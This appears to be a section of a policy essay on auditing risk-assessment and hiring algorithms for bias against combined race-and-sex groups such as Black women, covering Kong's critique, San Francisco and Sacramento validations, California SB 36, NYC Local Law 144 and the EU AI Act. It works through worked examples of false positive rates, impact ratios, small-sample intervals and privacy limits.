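### Kong's objection to equal statistics

Even if a developer overcame these difficulties, Kong would argue that equal error rates across subgroups do not make the tool fair to women of colour, because equal rates do not address racism and sexism themselves.

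Her main example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial face analysis, in which error rates were 21% to 35% for Black women and at most 0.3% for white men. An engineer might respond by adding more photographs of Black women to the training data, but that would not change the conditions that led to the shortage. Kong suggests that the people who collected the images may have treated white men as typical human beings without noticing, and that technology companies employ few Black women and few experts on racist and sexist stereotypes.

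Similarly, retraining a risk tool can equalise its false positive rates without changing whom police stop, who can afford a lawyer or what officials do with a high-risk label. Kong also criticises the assumption that fairness consists only of equal distribution. The equal-shares model illustrates part of the problem, since its false positive rates are almost equal only because it labels almost nobody high-risk.

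Researchers can still use statistics of this kind to detect harm. Buolamwini and Gebru discovered the problem by calculating error rates for each combination of sex and skin tone, and Kong relies on their figures. She asks researchers to study categories such as race and sex in relation to power, not to stop using them. Likewise, the 10-point gap in false positive rates between Black and white women on COMPAS's violent scale shows a specific harm to Black women, but does not explain why the gap exists.

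## Which groups audit rules require to be compared

California requires checks of pretrial risk tools for bias by gender, race and ethnicity, but it does not require checks for combinations of these, such as Black women. Separate tables for race and sex do not provide enough information to calculate the false positive rate for Black women. New York City requires comparisons of combined groups, but only for hiring software, and those comparisons use selection rates rather than false positive rates. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI do not list any groups to compare.

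### California's SB 36

California's *Senate Bill No. 36* (2019) requires local agencies that score people's risk before trial to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results. Validating a tool means measuring its accuracy and "any disparate effect or bias" based on "gender, race, or ethnicity". The law calls for "scientifically accepted methods" but does not name any, so an agency can comply without calculating a false positive rate.

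A study of San Francisco shows what this produces. Skog and Lacoe, in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (2021), examined 9,881 cases in which the city had scored people with the Public Safety Assessment and released them before trial. They counted a score of 4 or more as high risk and published these error rates:

| | Black | Latinx | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with no new arrest | 1,675 | 1,071 | 1,275 |
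| False positive rate, new arrest | 46% | 24% | 33% |
| False negative rate, new arrest | 40% | 59% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value, new arrest | 63% | 68% | 66% |
| False positive rate, new arrest, cut-off of 5 | 16% | 6% | 12% |
| False positive rate, missed court date | 23% | 13% | 22% |
| False positive rate, new violent arrest | 14% | 4% | 8% |

The gap between Black and white people for new arrests is 13 points, although the two groups had similar arrest rates at each score. With a cut-off of 5, the gap shrinks to 4 points.

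Skog and Lacoe tested sex separately and found that men's rate of new arrests was about 4 percentage points higher than that of women with the same score. They wrote in an appendix that they would calculate error rates for men and women, but their tables give these rates only by race and ethnicity. The number of men and women at each score, and the share with no new arrest, imply false positive rates of about 36% for men and 27% for women.

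The racial gap within each sex can't be worked out from the rates by race and the rates by sex. Suppose the cases with no new arrest included 300 Black women and 250 white women (both numbers are invented). Both columns below would then fit the rates for Black people, white people, men and women.

| False positive rate | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 50% | 46% |
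| White men | 34% | 38% |
| Black women | 28% | 46% |
| White women | 28% | 13% |
| Gap among men | 16 points | 8 points |
| Gap among women | 0 | 33 points |

In the first case, the city would have no racial gap to correct among women. In the second, the gap among women would be four times the gap among men.

Sacramento County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2022), a study of the same tool, also covers race and gender in separate sections. It tests how well the scores rank people and whether a score means the same thing for each group, but gives no false positive rates. Among people with the same score, Black people had fewer new arrests than white people but more new violent arrests, as with PATTERN. The study does not show whether this was true of both men and women.

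Small numbers do not fully explain the missing comparisons. Sacramento County reports results for a subgroup only if it has more than 200 members and the whole sample has at least 1,000. San Francisco's data included 1,550 cases involving women. If Black people made up the same share of these cases as of the full dataset, about 600 involved Black women, three times Sacramento's minimum for a subgroup.

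SB 36 also requires the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, to produce a statewide report each year. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024) covers 466,689 risk assessments and shows scores and outcomes by gender and by race or ethnicity, in separate figures. It measures predictive accuracy by the share of people at each score who came to court or stayed free of new charges or arrests, so it too contains no false positive rates.

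The law also required recommendations for reducing bias. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) offers four general ones and leaves each county to develop its own strategy.

The federal First Step Act does not require combined groups either, although PATTERN's reviewers do compare races within each sex.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring or promotion tools unless an auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to calculate results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women (Inside Privacy, *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*).

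The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 200 Black women, 200 Black men, 200 white women and 200 white men apply, and the software selects 40 of the Black women and 80 people from each other group. The selection rate is 30% for Black applicants and 40% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The ratio for women compared with men is also 0.75. The ratio for Black women compared with any other group is 0.50, which an auditor would miss by comparing only by race and only by sex.

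The impact ratio does not measure how often a tool makes mistakes. The table gives the ratio for COMPAS's violent scale in Broward County, calculated from Gursoy and Kakadiaris's counts for Black and white defendants. Defendants labeled low-risk count as selected.

| | Labelled low-risk | Impact ratio | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 85% | 1.00 | 13% |
| White men | 81% | 0.95 | 16% |
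| Black women | 75% | 0.87 | 23% |
| Black men | 59% | 0.70 | 33% |

A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Black women would pass that test, even though their false positive rate is 1.8 times that of white women. The impact ratio also counts everyone, including people who went on to reoffend, so it can be 1 even when false positive rates differ. It is still practical in hiring, because an employer cannot observe how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

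Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. They must still publish its size and selection rate, and justify leaving it out. Without this exemption, a tiny group could distort every ratio. If the software selects 6 of the 10 people in one group and 40% of each other group, every other group's rate is divided by 60%, which gives a ratio of 0.67.

A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small to compare. Among 400 applicants, a group of 10 makes up 2.5% and is not exempt. The 248 Native American women in the latest PATTERN review were only 0.6% of the people released, so a similar rule would exempt them, even though 248 people are enough for a rough estimate.

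Employers must publish a summary of the audit. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, the summary includes the number of applicants, the selection rates and impact ratios for combined groups, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.

Many employers may not comply with New York City's Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were possible violations in a small group of companies, so they do not give a citywide rate.

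The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An outsider cannot easily tell whether such an employer is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate, and that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

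### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, bans tools that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Other tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending count as high-risk. The Act's definition of these authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so it can cover prisons and probation services. A simple checklist with points that people set by hand might fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

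Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Their instructions to users must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for "specific persons or groups of persons".

The Act doesn't specify combined groups or an error measure. A developer could report a false positive rate for Black women under these provisions, but could also argue that separate results for race and sex are enough. The Act does remove one obstacle to combined checks by letting developers process data on racial or ethnic origin, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

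These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for law enforcement systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, the public may not see the results, because developers register law enforcement systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

### The case for requiring combined results

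The main reason to require results by race and sex together is that separate tables can conceal very different gaps among women, as the San Francisco example shows. A rule that requires only separate results also takes the same approach as the trial court in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*.

Outsiders usually cannot calculate false positive rates for race and sex together, because they lack the individual records. SB 36 forbids the Judicial Council to share those records without a research contract that protects privacy. The agency or its researchers already have the records, so adding a table of these rates would take them little extra work.

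A fixed format also prevents agencies from choosing which comparisons to publish after seeing the results. Without a fixed format, agencies might leave out an embarrassing gap or not think to look for one. If every county published the same table, researchers could check whether a gap among women in one county appears elsewhere.

### Small numbers, privacy and misleading comparisons

The most common objection is that combined groups are often too small. If a group has 30 people with no new arrest and a false positive rate of 30%, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 46%. A newspaper might report a large year-to-year change that was due to chance.

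The Judicial Council of California does not publish outcome rates based on fewer than 30 cases, partly for this reason. But a rate based on 31 people is hardly more reliable than one based on 29. Publishing the counts and an interval with every rate would be more informative. With 300 Black women and 250 white women, the interval for a racial gap would be about plus or minus 8 points, which is narrow enough to detect a gap of 33 points but not to reliably detect one of 5.

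Counts also let researchers combine data from several years or counties. If three counties each have 100 Black women with no new arrest, and a false positive rate of 30% among them, the margin of error is about 9 points in each county and 5 points for all three together. Pooling only makes sense if the counties use the same tool and cut-off, and even then it could hide differences between them.

A table of false positive rates by race and sex also needs fewer divisions than some tables agencies already publish, because it needs only two categories of score, high and low. The Judicial Council's figures, for example, show outcomes for each gender and each racial group at every score. San Francisco had only 75 cases involving women with the highest score, so dividing those by race would leave very few in some groups.

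But publishing more counts makes the privacy problem worse. If a small county reports that it released two Native American women and both had new arrests, anyone who knows one of them learns that she was arrested. The Judicial Council of California therefore also withholds counts below 30. Withholding one number may not be enough, because a reader can work it out by subtracting the published groups from the total for all women. The agency may have to withhold a second number or combine years or counties, and it could give the full table to a regulator in confidence.

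Another objection is that readers may mistake any difference in false positive rates for proof that the tool is biased. Confidence intervals don't prevent this, because a precisely measured gap can still have several explanations. But if an agency publishes counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group, readers can check whether groups with different false positive rates also have different reoffending rates. They still can't tell from these counts whether the arrest records are biased.

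Making more comparisons also turns up more differences that are due to chance, which is a reason to name the required comparisons in advance and keep the list short. A rule could require agencies to compare Black and white people within each sex, and to add other groups that are large enough to compare reliably.
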